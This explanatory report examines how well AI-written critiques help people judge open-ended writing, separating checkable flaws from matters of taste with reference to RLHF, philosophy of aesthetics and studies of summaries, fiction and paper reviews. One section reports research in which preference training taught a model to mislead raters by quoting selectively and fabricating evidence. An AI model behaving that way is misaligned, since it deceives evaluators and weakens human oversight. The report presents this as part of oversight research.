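# Objective flaws and matters of taste in critiques of open-ended writing

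## What is a model-written critique, and what is it for?

A model-written critique is a language model's statement, in ordinary language, that a text has a particular shortcoming, such as a summary that gets a date wrong or an essay that lacks a section the assignment asked for. A critic model is a language model trained or prompted to write such critiques. Critic models can work on computer programs and mathematical proofs, but much of what people ask language models to produce is open-ended writing, meaning text, such as a summary, essay, story or research proposal, for which many different answers are acceptable.

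An author might want critiques to improve a draft. AI safety researchers took them up because developers train language models on people's judgments of text, and people miss things when they judge.

### Training on human preferences

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and at that stage it tends to reproduce the patterns in that text, including harmful ones. Developers then use human judgments to steer it. The dominant method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes its simplest form in four steps. First, raters, the people a developer pays or recruits to judge texts, rank several possible outputs. Second, the developer combines the rankings where more than one rater has judged the same output. Third, the developer uses the rankings to train a reward model, which scores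 any output. Fourth, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring outputs more often.

The modern version began with video games and simulated robots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which showed the better behaviour. In some domains people found this easier than giving a numerical score. To turn choices into scores, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, then

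P(a rater prefers A to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 about 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it. Chess similarly uses the difference between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other. Training the reward model means adjusting r until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. For each comparison the penalty is −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), which is large when the model has scored the rejected output well above the preferred one.

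*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. Raters preferred the trained model's summaries to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries. The researchers also penalized the model for drifting far from its starting point, partly because a reward model's scores are unreliable on text unlike its training data.

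So the method works, but each comparison gives the reward model very little information. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) points out that a rater typically spends several minutes on a comparison that yields a single bit. If the rater picks A, the record does not show whether B contained a false statement or A merely had a livelier opening, and both reasons move the scores in the same direction. Coyne argues that raters' choices can play different roles. A rater may supply evidence about a fact, such as whether an output is true, or may stand in for the designers and should then answer as they would. A representative group of raters may also have some authority to decide what outputs should be like, when there is no correct answer for them to find. He recommends that developers collect these judgments separately.

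### When raters miss the flaw

A reward model learns what raters chose, whether or not they chose well. Random mistakes do limited harm because they tend to average out over enough comparisons. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. But when mistakes lean in one direction, the reward model learns them as if they were preferences.

Raters' mistakes do tend to favor assertive writing. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed models to answer either authoritatively or hesitantly, asked crowdworkers to mark the errors, and compared the results with their own careful marking of a sample. The crowdworkers reported too few factual errors, especially in assertive text. In a related experiment, different raters gave each output a single quality score, and factual errors lowered that score much less than a refusal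 to answer did. The researchers concede that their own marking is not a neutral standard, but the direction of the result is plausible because readers notice confidence immediately and have to work to check facts.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model trains against judgments like these. They used questions about long passages with known correct answers. The model chose one of two answers and argued for it, and raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. After preference training, raters approved the model's answers 6 to 9 percentage points more often, depending on the reward model, although the answers were hardly more accurate. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, raters' acceptance of the wrong answer rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70%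 with the other. The trained model had picked up habits such as quoting selectively and fabricating evidence.

The model in that experiment was small by current standards, and raters had only three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Raters with more time would presumably catch more, but careful reading takes time and training needs many judgments. The researchers distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse: whether an output is correct, whether a hurried person approves it, and what score the reward model gives it. Training optimizes the score. Critiques are meant to make the person's approval more accurate by pointing out a flaw before they decide.

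### Helping people to judge

The wider problem is called scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. The term also covers proposed methods that let people supervise AI work they could not reliably judge unaided.

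One of these is recursive reward modelling, which *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed when most of this work still concerned games. Developers first train a system on a task whose results people can judge directly. That system then helps people judge the results of a second system, which does something harder. People can use these judgments to train the second system, which may in turn help them judge a third. A person still gives the verdict at every stage, but relies more and more on assistants.

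Leike and colleagues' main example is training a system to write a fantasy novel. Reading a whole novel for each judgment would be far too slow, so an assistant summarises the plot, checks spelling and grammar, describes how the characters develop and assesses the flow of the prose. They group these jobs together because each is simpler than writing a novel and most educated people could do them. However, the jobs differ in how a person would check the assistant's work. A person can settle most complaints about spelling with a dictionary but has no comparable authority to consult about the flow of the prose.

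The proposal assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. For example, finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take extremely long, but checking a proposed route is quick. Leike and colleagues allow for exceptions, such as bare yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer may be as hard as giving it. They also name two ways the scheme could go wrong. The assistants' jobs have to cover every aspect of the result, because the new system might take any neglected aspect in an undesirable direction. Small mistakes by an early assistant might also lead to larger ones later, and Leike and colleagues leave open whether this would happen.

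For critiques, the assumption is that judging a critique should be easier than finding the flaw. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested a version of it with 32 graduates and five sets of exam questions. Some participants answered directly, some answered after comparing two earlier answers, and some answered after also reading two critiques of those answers. On mathematics, their accuracy was 66%, 83% and 91% respectively. Participants who read critiques had more people's work to draw on, so the researchers also compared them with a majority vote among several critique writers at similar total effort. Against that baseline, their advantage shrank to between zero and four percentage points, depending on the exam. All the questions were multiple-choice with an answer key, so the experiment modestly supports the assumption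 where a right answer exists, but doesn't test it for a case like the novel.

All of this is still closer to research than to practice. In October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reported no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production.

### One critique at work

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries. In one of their examples, the source is a short first-person story about a quiet king who gives no orders, does the work himself and takes the narrator adventuring. The story ends by thanking "king Steve" and then calling him "Minecraft Steve", after the video game. Asked to summarise the story's setting, the model answered that it takes place in a medieval kingdom with the king as its main character. The critique was, "The answer should mention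 that the setting is a video game." A revised answer then placed the medieval kingdom in Minecraft.

A reader who skimmed the story could easily have accepted the first answer. The critique lets that reader check the answer by looking only at the end of the story. How clear the flaw is depends on the request. The request was about the setting, so leaving out the game is a plain omission. If the request had been about the king's character, readers could disagree about whether the answer should mention the game.

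Saunders and colleagues split the work around such an example into separate tasks, and three of them matter most for what follows.

| Task | What the judge or critic sees | What it has to produce | In the "King Steve" example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether the text is flawed | The request and the answer | Yes or no | Yes |
| Name the flaw | The request and the answer | A critique | The setting is a video game |
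| Judge whether the critique is valid | The request, the answer and the critique | Yes or no | Yes |

A system can do well at one of these and badly at another. It may correctly predict that readers will find fault with a summary but fail to write a critique that identifies the fault. A critic that has to write something about every text will invent flaws in texts that have none, unless its critiques are filtered. Saunders and colleagues had their critic write a critique even for a perfect answer, and used separate scores to decide whether to ask for a critique and whether to trust it.

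In oversight, the third task falls to a person. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), a plain-language account of the same project, expresses the hope that assistants will eventually do all the cognitive labour of evaluation and leave people to communicate their preferences. Until then, a critique's value depends on whether the reader can tell a valid complaint from one that only seems valid. In the OpenAI experiments, people who saw model-written critiques reported about 50% more flaws, but the researchers acknowledge that a misleading critique of a good summary may look just like a good critique of a poor one.

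Critiques of code and mathematics can often avoid this difficulty. If a critic claims that a program fails on a certain input, anyone can run the program on that input, and a unit test (a small automatic check of one piece of a program) does so without human judgment. If the critic points to a wrong step in a proof, a competent reader can examine that step alone. Saunders and colleagues built some artificial tasks with this property. In one, a model adds 505,579 and 900,050 and answers 1,505,629, and the critique is that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. Checking this takes a few seconds and doesn't depend on the checker's taste.

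Now suppose the critic says of a short story, "The opening is weak." Nobody can check this by running code or looking up a line. The critic can give reasons, perhaps that the first page describes the weather and nothing happens, and some readers will be persuaded. Others will like the slow start, and they haven't necessarily misread anything. Saunders and colleagues wrote that where raters' preferences differ, critiques may not make sense as a training signal, and it may be impossible to write a text that nobody can criticise. They added that a strong critic could still be useful there, since each rater could pick out the complaints that mattered to them. But if training treats those complaints as errors, the model learns the taste of whoever accepted them. How far critiques can help people supervise open-ended writing therefore depends on how many complaints anyone can confirm regardless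 of taste, like the remark about Minecraft, and how many depend on taste, like the remark about the opening.

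## What separates a checkable flaw from a matter of taste?

The remark about Minecraft and the remark about a weak opening are easy to tell apart. Most complaints about prose are harder to place, and one short text can attract complaints of every kind. Take an invented news item about a suspension bridge, in which the hangers are the steel rods that hold up the roadway:

> The Harrow Bridge closed on 14 March 2019 after inspectors found cracks in two of its steel hangers. Road salt had corroded the steel, and the county had not repainted it since 2004. Overweight lorries, which crossed the bridge about twice a month, had added to the strain. Repairs took seven months and cost £4.2 million. A second bridge of the same design, nine miles upstream, remains open, and nobody has inspected its hangers since 2012.

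Someone asks a language model to "summarise the causes and the cost". The model answers:

> The present summary concerns the Harrow Bridge. The said structure closed on 14 March 2018, following the discovery of cracks in two hangers. Overweight lorries regularly traversed the bridge and thereby subjected it to additional strain. Corrosion was also present. Repairs to the three cracked hangers required seven months. One may therefore conclude that stricter enforcement of the weight limit would have prevented the closure.

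A critic could make at least eight complaints about this answer.

| Complaint | Class | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The year is wrong | Checkable flaw | The first sentence of the news item |
| The number of cracked hangers changes from two to three | Checkable flaw | The summary alone |
| The cost is missing | Checkable flaw | The request and the summary |
| The second bridge is missing | Judgment call | Reasons about what the reader needs to know |
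| The lorries look like the main cause | Judgment call | Reasons about how much weight each cause deserves |
| The conclusion about enforcement is weak | Judgment call | Reasons about how far the evidence supports it |
| The opening is dull | Matter of taste | Nothing that binds every reader |
| The tone is too formal | Matter of taste | Nothing, unless the request sets a tone |

A checkable flaw is one that a person can confirm against a source, a fact, the text itself or the instructions, regardless of their preferences. A judgment call is a complaint about importance, emphasis or the strength of an argument. People can give better or worse reasons for it, but no fixed check settles it. A complaint is a matter of taste if informed readers can disagree about it without any of them being wrong.

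The complaint about the lorries shows why judgment calls need a class of their own. The summary is accurate about the lorries, but it uses thirteen words on them and four on corrosion, although in the news item corrosion comes first and the lorries only "added to the strain". Anyone can count the words, but no rule fixes how many each cause should get. A defender of the summary might say that everyone knows steel rusts and that the lorries are the news. That is a reason, and a critic can reply that two lorries a month is not many.

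Whether a complaint is about a checkable flaw or a matter of taste also depends on the request. If the user had asked for a summary that a twelve-year-old could enjoy, "traversed" and "the said structure" would be much easier to fault. If the user had forbidden conclusions that the news item does not state, the last sentence would break that instruction, and the complaint about it would be checkable.

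### Two kinds of omission

Every summary leaves out most of its source, so an omission is a flaw only if the missing information belonged in the summary. If a user asked for the cost and the summary doesn't give it, readers can confirm the flaw whether or not they care about the cost themselves.

Nobody asked about the second bridge, so a critic who thinks the summary should mention it has to argue that anyone who learns why these hangers cracked would want to know about others like them. That argument is strong and might persuade nearly every reader, but it depends on a view of what the summary is for, and a lawyer working only on the Harrow Bridge repairs could reasonably reject that view.

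A narrow request therefore makes more omissions checkable. Saunders and colleagues built their dataset from over 6,000 such requests, each about one aspect of a passage. They typically also included a topic that the passage doesn't cover, for which the right answer is empty. But even a narrow request needs some interpretation. "The cost" surely covers the £4.2 million, but whether the request also covers seven months of detours for local drivers is a judgment call.

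### Four tests and where they fail

The most obvious test is whether a standard exists independently of the critic, such as the news item or the request. This works well for the year and the cost. It fails when the standard doesn't cover the point in dispute. In the case of the lorries, critic and defender can both cite the news item, but it doesn't settle how much space a cause should get.

One can also look for a procedure that gives the same result whoever carries it out. To check the year, one compares two numbers. But a repeatable procedure may not measure what the complaint is about. A program could score formality from sentence length and rare words and return the same score every time. That score would not show that the summary is *too* formal, because somebody still has to decide how formal it should be.

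A more demanding test is whether several informed readers, given the source, the request and enough time, reach the same answer. Agreement statistics measure this, though usually for ordinary raters with limited time. Some philosophers think that people can fail to agree even where there is a right answer. Davis (2015), in *Faultless disagreement, cognitive command, and epistemic peers*, defends the view that two people can have all the relevant information, use the same standards and reason without fault, and still disagree about a claim on which only one of them is right. Max Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement*, finds this puzzling. If neither person has overlooked or mishandled anything, it is hard to see how one of them reached a false conclusion, and surely that person should have been more cautious. The dispute matters less in practice, because readers seldom have all the evidence.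 Two engineers with the same incomplete file, for example, could easily disagree for years about whether the hangers would have cracked without the lorries.

The remaining test is whether a disagreement could survive once both sides have corrected any mistakes about what they are judging. The simpler test of whether one side could be mistaken comes closest to the definition of a matter of taste, but people can make mistakes about matters of taste too. In one of Kölbel's examples, Bob thinks one film star is prettier than another because he has forgotten what the second looked like, and a photograph might change his mind. A reader who calls the summary's opening dull after looking at the wrong document has made a similar error.

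The word "mistaken" can also mean either that someone went wrong in reaching a view or that the view itself is false. Wright (2021), in *Alethic Pluralism, Deflationism, and Faultless Disagreement*, counts a disagreement as faultless only if nobody is mistaken in either sense. Someone who checks the summary against a misprinted copy of the news item could carefully confirm the year 2018 and still be wrong. Showing that both sides took proper care therefore doesn't show that a complaint is a matter of taste.

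Wright had earlier proposed a related test called Cognitive Command. Roughly, a topic passes if we can know in advance that any disagreement about it involves a failing in how someone formed their view. Piazza (2005), in *Trivializing Cognitive Command*, objects that topics pass too easily. He argues that people who disagree about a claim also disagree about whether the available evidence supports it, so at least one of them must have misjudged or ignored the evidence. If he is right, even "the opening is dull" passes, and the test no longer separates taste from fact. The objection is weaker if readers' reactions are the only evidence about the opening, since each reader may then have judged their own evidence correctly.

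### Fact, cost and agreement

The tests conflict partly because they track three different properties: whether there is a fact of the matter, how much effort it takes to check, and whether people agree. The wrong year is a checkable flaw by all three, because there is a correct year, checking it takes seconds, and everyone who checks will agree.

Suppose a critic says that the news item itself is wrong and that overweight lorries crossed the bridge every day. That claim is either true or false, but if the county kept no records, checking it might take months of interviews and still fail. Wright (2001), in *On Being in a Quandary*, lists similar factual claims, including that infant mortality was significantly higher in Victorian times than in Roman times. He notes that data may be hard to find and that vague words, such as "significantly" here or "regularly" in the bridge summary, can prolong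 a dispute. Such a flaw is objective, even though a rater with three minutes couldn't confirm it and two historians might disagree about it.

The reverse case is a preference that everyone shares. Suppose all twelve people in the county's press office dislike openings that announce a summary. A show of hands would establish that they share this dislike, but it wouldn't make the opening an error, and next year's staff might not mind it. If the twelve served as raters, a record of their choices alone would not show whether they had rejected an error or something they all happened to dislike.

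People who write criteria for judging text also confuse matters of taste with checkable flaws. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) study rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring a text. They distinguish subjective language from "ungrounded verification", where a criterion calls for a check but gives the judge nothing to check against. "The tone is pleasant" would have the first fault, and "the figures are correct", with no figures supplied, would have the second. The researchers deliberately introduced each fault into 60 sound rubrics and trained a simple classifier to identify the fault from numerical measurements of the rubric. These two faults were one of the two pairs the classifier most often confused. Claude Opus 4.8, which read the rubrics directly, identified none of the 60 cases of ungrounded verification.

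### Hume's competent critics

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste*, gives a reason to doubt that "dull opening" is purely a matter of taste, as the classification so far treats it. He begins with the view that "all sentiment is right", because a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, whereas only one of a thousand different opinions about a matter of fact can be true. He accepts this contrast but thinks people treat tastes as equal only when the works being compared are close in quality. Nobody, he argues, takes seriously a reader who ranks the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton.

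Hume argues that beauty lies in what people feel, but that certain qualities in objects are naturally suited to produce that feeling, and some people detect those qualities better than others. He illustrates this with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask and call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume adds that the men's palates would have been just as fine if nobody had emptied the cask, though this would have been harder to prove.

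The key shows that there was iron in the cask, but not that a trace of iron makes wine worse. Hume relies on critics for that judgment. His standard of taste is the "joint verdict" of people with good sense and a delicate feeling for detail, who have practised, compared many works and freed themselves of prejudice. They also need time, since Hume thinks a first reading involves a "flutter or hurry of thought" that confuses judgment.

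The main objection to Hume's account is that it is circular. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* explains, good works seem to be those that true critics endorse, and true critics those who endorse good works. Hume can answer that we identify critics by their five qualities, and he insists that having them is a question of fact. But someone must still judge whether a critic's feelings are delicate enough or whether they have made the right comparisons, and those judgments also require taste, so the circle becomes a regress. Hume's reply is stronger for practice and prejudice, which leave some evidence in a person's history, than for delicacy.

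Hume allows that good critics can differ through no fault of their own, because of their temperaments or the customs of their era and country. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty. Readers also differ over whether they like concise or rich prose. Hume calls such preferences "innocent and unavoidable". Scholars disagree about how much disagreement Hume allows, and some hold that his true critics are ideal judges who never differ.

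On this account, whether "the opening is dull" is a judgment call or a matter of taste depends on where the reaction comes from. Hume says we should judge every work by its purpose, and the purpose of a summary is to inform. An experienced editor could point out that the first sentence tells users only what they already know, since they asked for the summary. If other experienced editors agreed, Hume would count the dullness as a real defect, and in this report's terms the complaint would be a judgment call. If one editor enjoys a slow, formal start and another doesn't, the complaint is a matter of taste.

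### Kölbel's faultless disagreement

Kölbel asks whether faultless disagreement is possible. He defines it as a case in which one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. In his example, Olivia thinks Matisse is a better artist than Picasso, and Felicity thinks the opposite. Both know the paintings well and have thought about them. Most people would say that neither is at fault.

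A short argument seems to rule this out. Let Anna believe that the summary's opening is dull, and Ben that it isn't.

1. If the opening is dull, Ben believes something untrue.
2. If the opening isn't dull, Anna believes something untrue.
3. It is a mistake to believe something untrue.
4. So either Anna or Ben has made a mistake.

A realist about taste accepts that someone in such a disagreement is wrong, and adds that we may never find out who. Kölbel objects that this ignores an obvious difference in how people behave. Two people who count the chairs in a room and get different numbers will count again, but people who disagree about whether sardines are tasty don't assume that anyone has made a mistake.

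Another response is that "dull" means "dull to me", so Anna and Ben are each describing themselves and both are right. Kölbel replies that people treat "this is better" differently from "I prefer this". Suppose someone believes on Monday that Matisse is better, but changes his mind by Wednesday after studying more paintings. He will then say that his Monday belief was false, although it was true on Monday that he preferred Matisse.

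Kölbel's own solution is to change the third step. Each person has a perspective, which assigns true or false to every claim, and a person is mistaken only if they believe something untrue from their own perspective. On objective matters, such as the year the bridge closed, the rules for forming beliefs don't allow perspectives to differ. On what he calls discretionary matters they can differ, so Anna and Ben may both be right. Even on these matters, people have to use words correctly. Someone who calls chocolate ice cream delicious but has no wish to eat it under normal conditions hasn't mastered the word "delicious", and Anna wouldn't have mastered "dull" if she applied it to every opening she enjoyed.

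The relativist solution has odd consequences. The entry on relativism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it lets a person say that pretzels are not tasty, that John believes they are, and that John is not mistaken. Dugas (2018) argues in *Relativism, Faultlessness, and the Epistemology of Disagreement* that if both beliefs can be true at once, they don't contradict each other, so there was no disagreement. He adds that arguing would be pointless, because if Anna ought to believe what is true by her own standard, Ben would lead her into a mistake by persuading her to adopt his view.

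Iacona's *Faultless or Disagreement* offers a simpler explanation of why such disputes seem to have both features. Two wine connoisseurs each pay €100 for a bottle, one a Barolo and the other a Barbaresco. One says the Barolo is better, the other says the Barbaresco is, and they soon change the subject. Then a friend brings €0.99 boxed wine and says the Barolo is no better than that. This time the connoisseurs argue, because they believe anyone with enough experience would agree with them. Iacona thinks "better" meant "I like it more" in the first conversation, so nobody was at fault, but nobody really disagreed either. In the second, it meant better for people in general or for a suitable judge, so somebody was wrong.

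Iacona's account also suggests a way to sort complaints by asking whether the person would accept a rewording. If Anna is content with "I would have liked a livelier opening", her complaint is a matter of taste. If she insists that county officials will stop reading after the first sentence, she has made a claim that could be tested with some of those officials. Kölbel would put her original complaint among discretionary matters, where she and Ben can both be right. Iacona would say that we don't yet know what she meant, and readers can't find out from a critique that consists only of "the opening is dull".

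### How much a flaw matters

The class of a complaint doesn't determine how serious it is. The wrong year is one of the most certain flaws in the bridge summary and probably one of the least important, because the user asked about causes and cost. Whether the summary should have mentioned the second bridge is a judgment call, but if that bridge's hangers are cracking too, the omission could matter more than all the other flaws together. For an insurer who needs to know which year's policy applies, the wrong year might matter more than the omission. Severity depends on what the reader will do with the text, so it requires a separate judgment even when the flaw itself is beyond dispute.

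A quibble is a complaint that may be true but is too minor to change the verdict on a text. Quibbles are easy to miss when a single label covers both truth and importance, like the "valid and helpful" label that Saunders and colleagues used for critiques. A "no" could mean that the critic invented the flaw, or that the flaw is real but not worth mentioning.

Aich and colleagues measured importance separately from truth. They used a method from educational testing in which a panel votes on whether each criterion in a rubric is essential. If n of N members vote yes, the criterion scores (n − N/2) / (N/2), which runs from −1 to 1. With five members, four votes give 0.6 and two votes give −0.2. The researchers then compared these scores with the weights human experts had given the same criteria. In 10 of 48 rubrics, criteria the panel rated less essential tended to carry more points. The panel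 consisted of expert characters played by a language model, so the result shows a mismatch between the model's votes and the human weights, and either could be wrong. Either way, the weights affect the score. If a rubric for the bridge summary gave three points for the right year and one for stating the cost, a summary that omitted the cost could still earn three quarters of the marks.

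## How much of what critics say about prose can be checked?

No study has directly measured what share of real complaints about prose can be confirmed regardless of taste. But researchers have sorted complaints for other purposes, such as training a critic model or learning what editors change, and their categories allow a rough estimate. For summaries and for reviews of research papers, a reasonable guess is about half, with a wide margin of error. For fiction, the share is much lower.

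### The OpenAI experiment with summaries

The most detailed early evidence dates from 2022, when Saunders and colleagues tested whether a model's critiques help raters find flaws in summaries. The source passages were 2,048 to 3,840 tokens long, longer than any the critic had trained on, because the researchers expected critiques to help more with long texts. For each request, a model wrote one summary and a person wrote two, one honestly and one with a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect. Six raters worked on each request, so each summary had one rater with critiques and one without.

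Raters wrote down every flaw they could find, reading only as much of the passage as they needed. Those with help also saw eight critiques from the model, minus any duplicates, along with the model's score for how helpful each one was. They could adopt a critique with a click and then edit it, though they edited only 15% of those they adopted. For each complaint, the rater chose one of four categories:

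- coverage, if the summary lacked relevant information from the passage;
- accuracy, if it gave incorrect information;
- coherence, if it was poorly written, confusing or nonsensical;
- other.

The rater also marked the flaw as minor, medium, major or critical, with each level about twice as severe as the one below.

Seeing the model's critiques made raters more critical. Without the critiques, they found fault with 54% of the model's summaries and rated the summaries 5.6 out of 7 on average. With them, they found fault with 78%, and the average fell to 4.9. They took about as long either way. Complaints increased in every category and at every severity, but coverage complaints and minor complaints increased most. Most of the model's critiques concerned coverage, an emphasis it probably picked up from its training on critiques by the same pool of raters. Current models are far stronger, and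 their critiques may focus on different things.

Raters with help found the intended flaw in misleading summaries 45% of the time, compared with 27% for raters without it. They also made more complaints, which is useful only if the complaints are valid. To test this, the researchers asked the people who had written the summaries, and so knew what was wrong with them, to judge the complaints. The writers judged 71% valid when raters had help and 73% when they didn't, so the extra complaints were about as sound as the rest. The number of valid complaints per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. But more than a quarter of complaints were judged invalid in both conditions, and each verdict was one person's opinion. The researchers acknowledge that they had no objective way to judge the quality of a summary or a critique.

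Raters also judged which of several critiques was more helpful. They agreed on about 75% of these comparisons, no more than when they compared summaries. Random choices between two options would agree half the time. Agreement should have been higher if critiques were much easier to judge than summaries, but the 75% reflects disagreement about importance as well as truth. Two raters can accept that a summary has a wrong date and lacks a name, and still disagree about which complaint is more useful.

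### Omissions and irrelevant details

Coverage was the largest category, so the estimate depends mainly on whether people can check coverage complaints. For some of their data, Saunders and colleagues had raters highlight the relevant part of the passage, so a reader can quickly confirm that the summary left information out. Whether the summary needed that information is usually a judgment call, as with the second bridge in the news item.

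The paper's appendix includes ten cases drawn at random from those where every rater with help had adopted at least one model critique. Raters made 78 complaints in these cases and filed 41 under coverage, 27 under accuracy and 10 under coherence.

Nine of the coverage complaints are hard to dispute, because the summary was blank although the passage discussed the topic. Many of the others resemble a case about asynchronous programming, a way for a computer to handle several tasks at once. A person had summarised the passage's discussion of it in one sentence. The rater without help gave that sentence 7 out of 7. The rater with help gave it 5 and reported a major omission, because it didn't explain that tasks release the processor while they wait. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether the first rater overlooked this explanation in the passage or thought one sentence was enough.

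Whether the human labels count a critique as helpful sometimes depends on a single word. When the model was asked what was strange about a story, it answered that the story's world had an eighth day. The critique that this answer "could mention the Transitioners" is labeled helpful, but the critique that it "should mention the Transitioners" is not. The distinction is defensible, since "should" is stronger than "could", but looking up the Transitioners in the story wouldn't show which word was right.

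The coherence complaints are much the same, and hardly anyone complained about style. Nine of the ten objected to material the rater considered irrelevant, such as a sentence about how many people the Isle of Man's customs division employs. Like omission, irrelevance concerns what belongs in the summary. Raters also classified it inconsistently, putting the same complaint, "The response includes extraneous information not useful for the task", under coverage in one case and coherence in another.

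If only accuracy complaints and blank answers count as checkable, the share is 36 of 78, or 46%. If every omission also counts, because a reader can at least confirm that the information is missing, the share is 68 of 78, or 87%. The lower figure better fits the definition of a checkable flaw, but it may be slightly too high, since some accuracy complaints also need interpretation. One rater, for example, objected that admiration for a man's creativity was not evidence of his character.

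The share of complaints that can be checked also depends on whether someone planted a flaw in the text. On the narrower count, 20 of the 30 complaints about misleading summaries were checkable, compared with 16 of the 48 about honest ones. Ten cases are too few for a precise comparison, but the direction makes sense because the researchers asked for misleading summaries that were clearly wrong once a reader had found the flaw. Mistakes in ordinary writing don't have to meet that requirement, so experiments with planted flaws may make critique look more checkable than it is on ordinary text.

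A related project suggests that raters don't always act on their own views about what a summary needs. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) asked each rater to name the most important shortcoming of a model's summary of a Reddit post, with the same four categories as a guide, and then to write an ideal summary of at most 48 tokens. Other workers judged that the ideal summary addressed the shortcoming only 74% of the time. The length limit may explain much of the gap, since adding one detail to so short a summary often means dropping another. A rater could sincerely complain that a detail was missing and then leave it out too.

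### Edits to fiction

Unlike summaries, short stories usually have no source, so complaints about them are different. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) hired 18 trained writers to edit 1,057 paragraphs by three language models of the time. About three quarters of the paragraphs were literary fiction, and the rest were creative non-fiction such as travel writing. The writers made 8,035 edits and put each into one of seven categories, which the researchers had developed from an earlier round of editing by eight writers. An edit implies a complaint about the words it changes, although it is not itself a critique.

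Awkward wording accounted for 28% of the edits, poor sentence structure for 20%, unnecessary exposition for 18% and clichés for 17%. The remaining 17% covered overly ornate prose, lack of detail and inconsistent tense. There was no category for factual errors. The writers could have added one under "other", but they chose that option only ten times, and the researchers' examples concern problems like repetitive sentences and mixed metaphors.

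Of the seven categories, inconsistent tense comes closest to a checkable flaw, because a reader can find it in the text alone. The label is still unreliable. In the researchers' own example, the writer changed "began to drift" to "drifted", although both are in the past tense. Some complaints about sentence structure, such as those about run-on sentences, can also be checked. But much of the editing was a matter of taste. One writer, for example, objected to "seemed to amplify" as inelegant but "not technically wrong".

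The researchers also used a language model to measure how similar each edited phrase was to the original. They classed 70% of the edits other than deletions as preserving the meaning. Such edits are unlikely to correct errors of fact, though the researchers admit that their cut-off for similarity is somewhat arbitrary.

Even when a model has been given explicit instructions, checking whether it followed them can require judgment. The researchers told the models to avoid clichés, but someone still has to decide what counts as one. When three writers edited the same paragraph, all three objected to the simile "like an unsolvable riddle", but two called it a cliché and the third called it unnecessary exposition. The researchers think both labels can be right, because an overused phrase often tells readers something they could have inferred.

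### Reviews of research papers

A reviewer of a research paper can check claims against a long text but must also judge whether the work is new, important and convincing. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly measuring the share of reviewers' claims that can be checked. The researchers split reviews of 84 papers from two large machine-learning conferences into 800 separate claims. A language model, o4-mini, classed 444 (55.5%) as objective and 356 as subjective.

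This probably overstates the share for complete reviews, because the researchers had removed rhetorical questions, speculation and other remarks that nobody could verify. The objective class is also broad enough to include complaints about missing experiments, which raise the same difficulty as omissions from a summary. Some claims in a review describe the paper rather than criticize it.

The researchers then asked whether the paper supported each claim. Two language models answered separately, and a person decided where they differed. The paper supported 207 claims, partly supported 93 and did not support 141. It didn't contain enough information to judge the other 359, or 45%. Some of those may be checkable elsewhere. For example, a reader would have to find an earlier study to confirm that it used the same method.

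Objective claims needed a human decision to settle them slightly more often than subjective ones did, 41% of the time compared with 38%. The researchers also produced a second set of labels from the discussion between authors and reviewers, without using the paper. The two sets matched for only 175 of the 800 claims, or 22%. About 20% would match by chance, given how often each label occurred. Authors may concede part of a complaint to be diplomatic, or reply with information that isn't in the paper, so their response is a poor substitute for checking the paper.

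Even so, the discussions show that many complaints are checkable and false. In *CoCoReviewBench*, Deng, Ke and colleagues (2026) studied reviews of 3,900 papers from the same two conferences. They used language models to find places where authors rejected a reviewer's point, and relied on the meta-review, an overall assessment that draws on the individual reviews, to decide who was right. By this test, 37% of reviews contained at least one mistaken opinion. Most disagreements arose because someone had misunderstood the paper or missed a detail. The researchers call the meta-review a coarse guide, so the exact figure is uncertain. But a reader can confirm or refute some complaints by checking the paper, such as a complaint that it lacks a particular comparison.

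Other studies of reviews use labels that sound like checkability but mean something else. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey, describes RevUtil, a dataset in which people scored 1,430 review comments for "verifiability". The score measures whether a comment gives reasons. The scoring model is given only the comment, not the paper, so a false complaint backed by a detailed reason could still score well.

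### How the source and the unit of counting change the share

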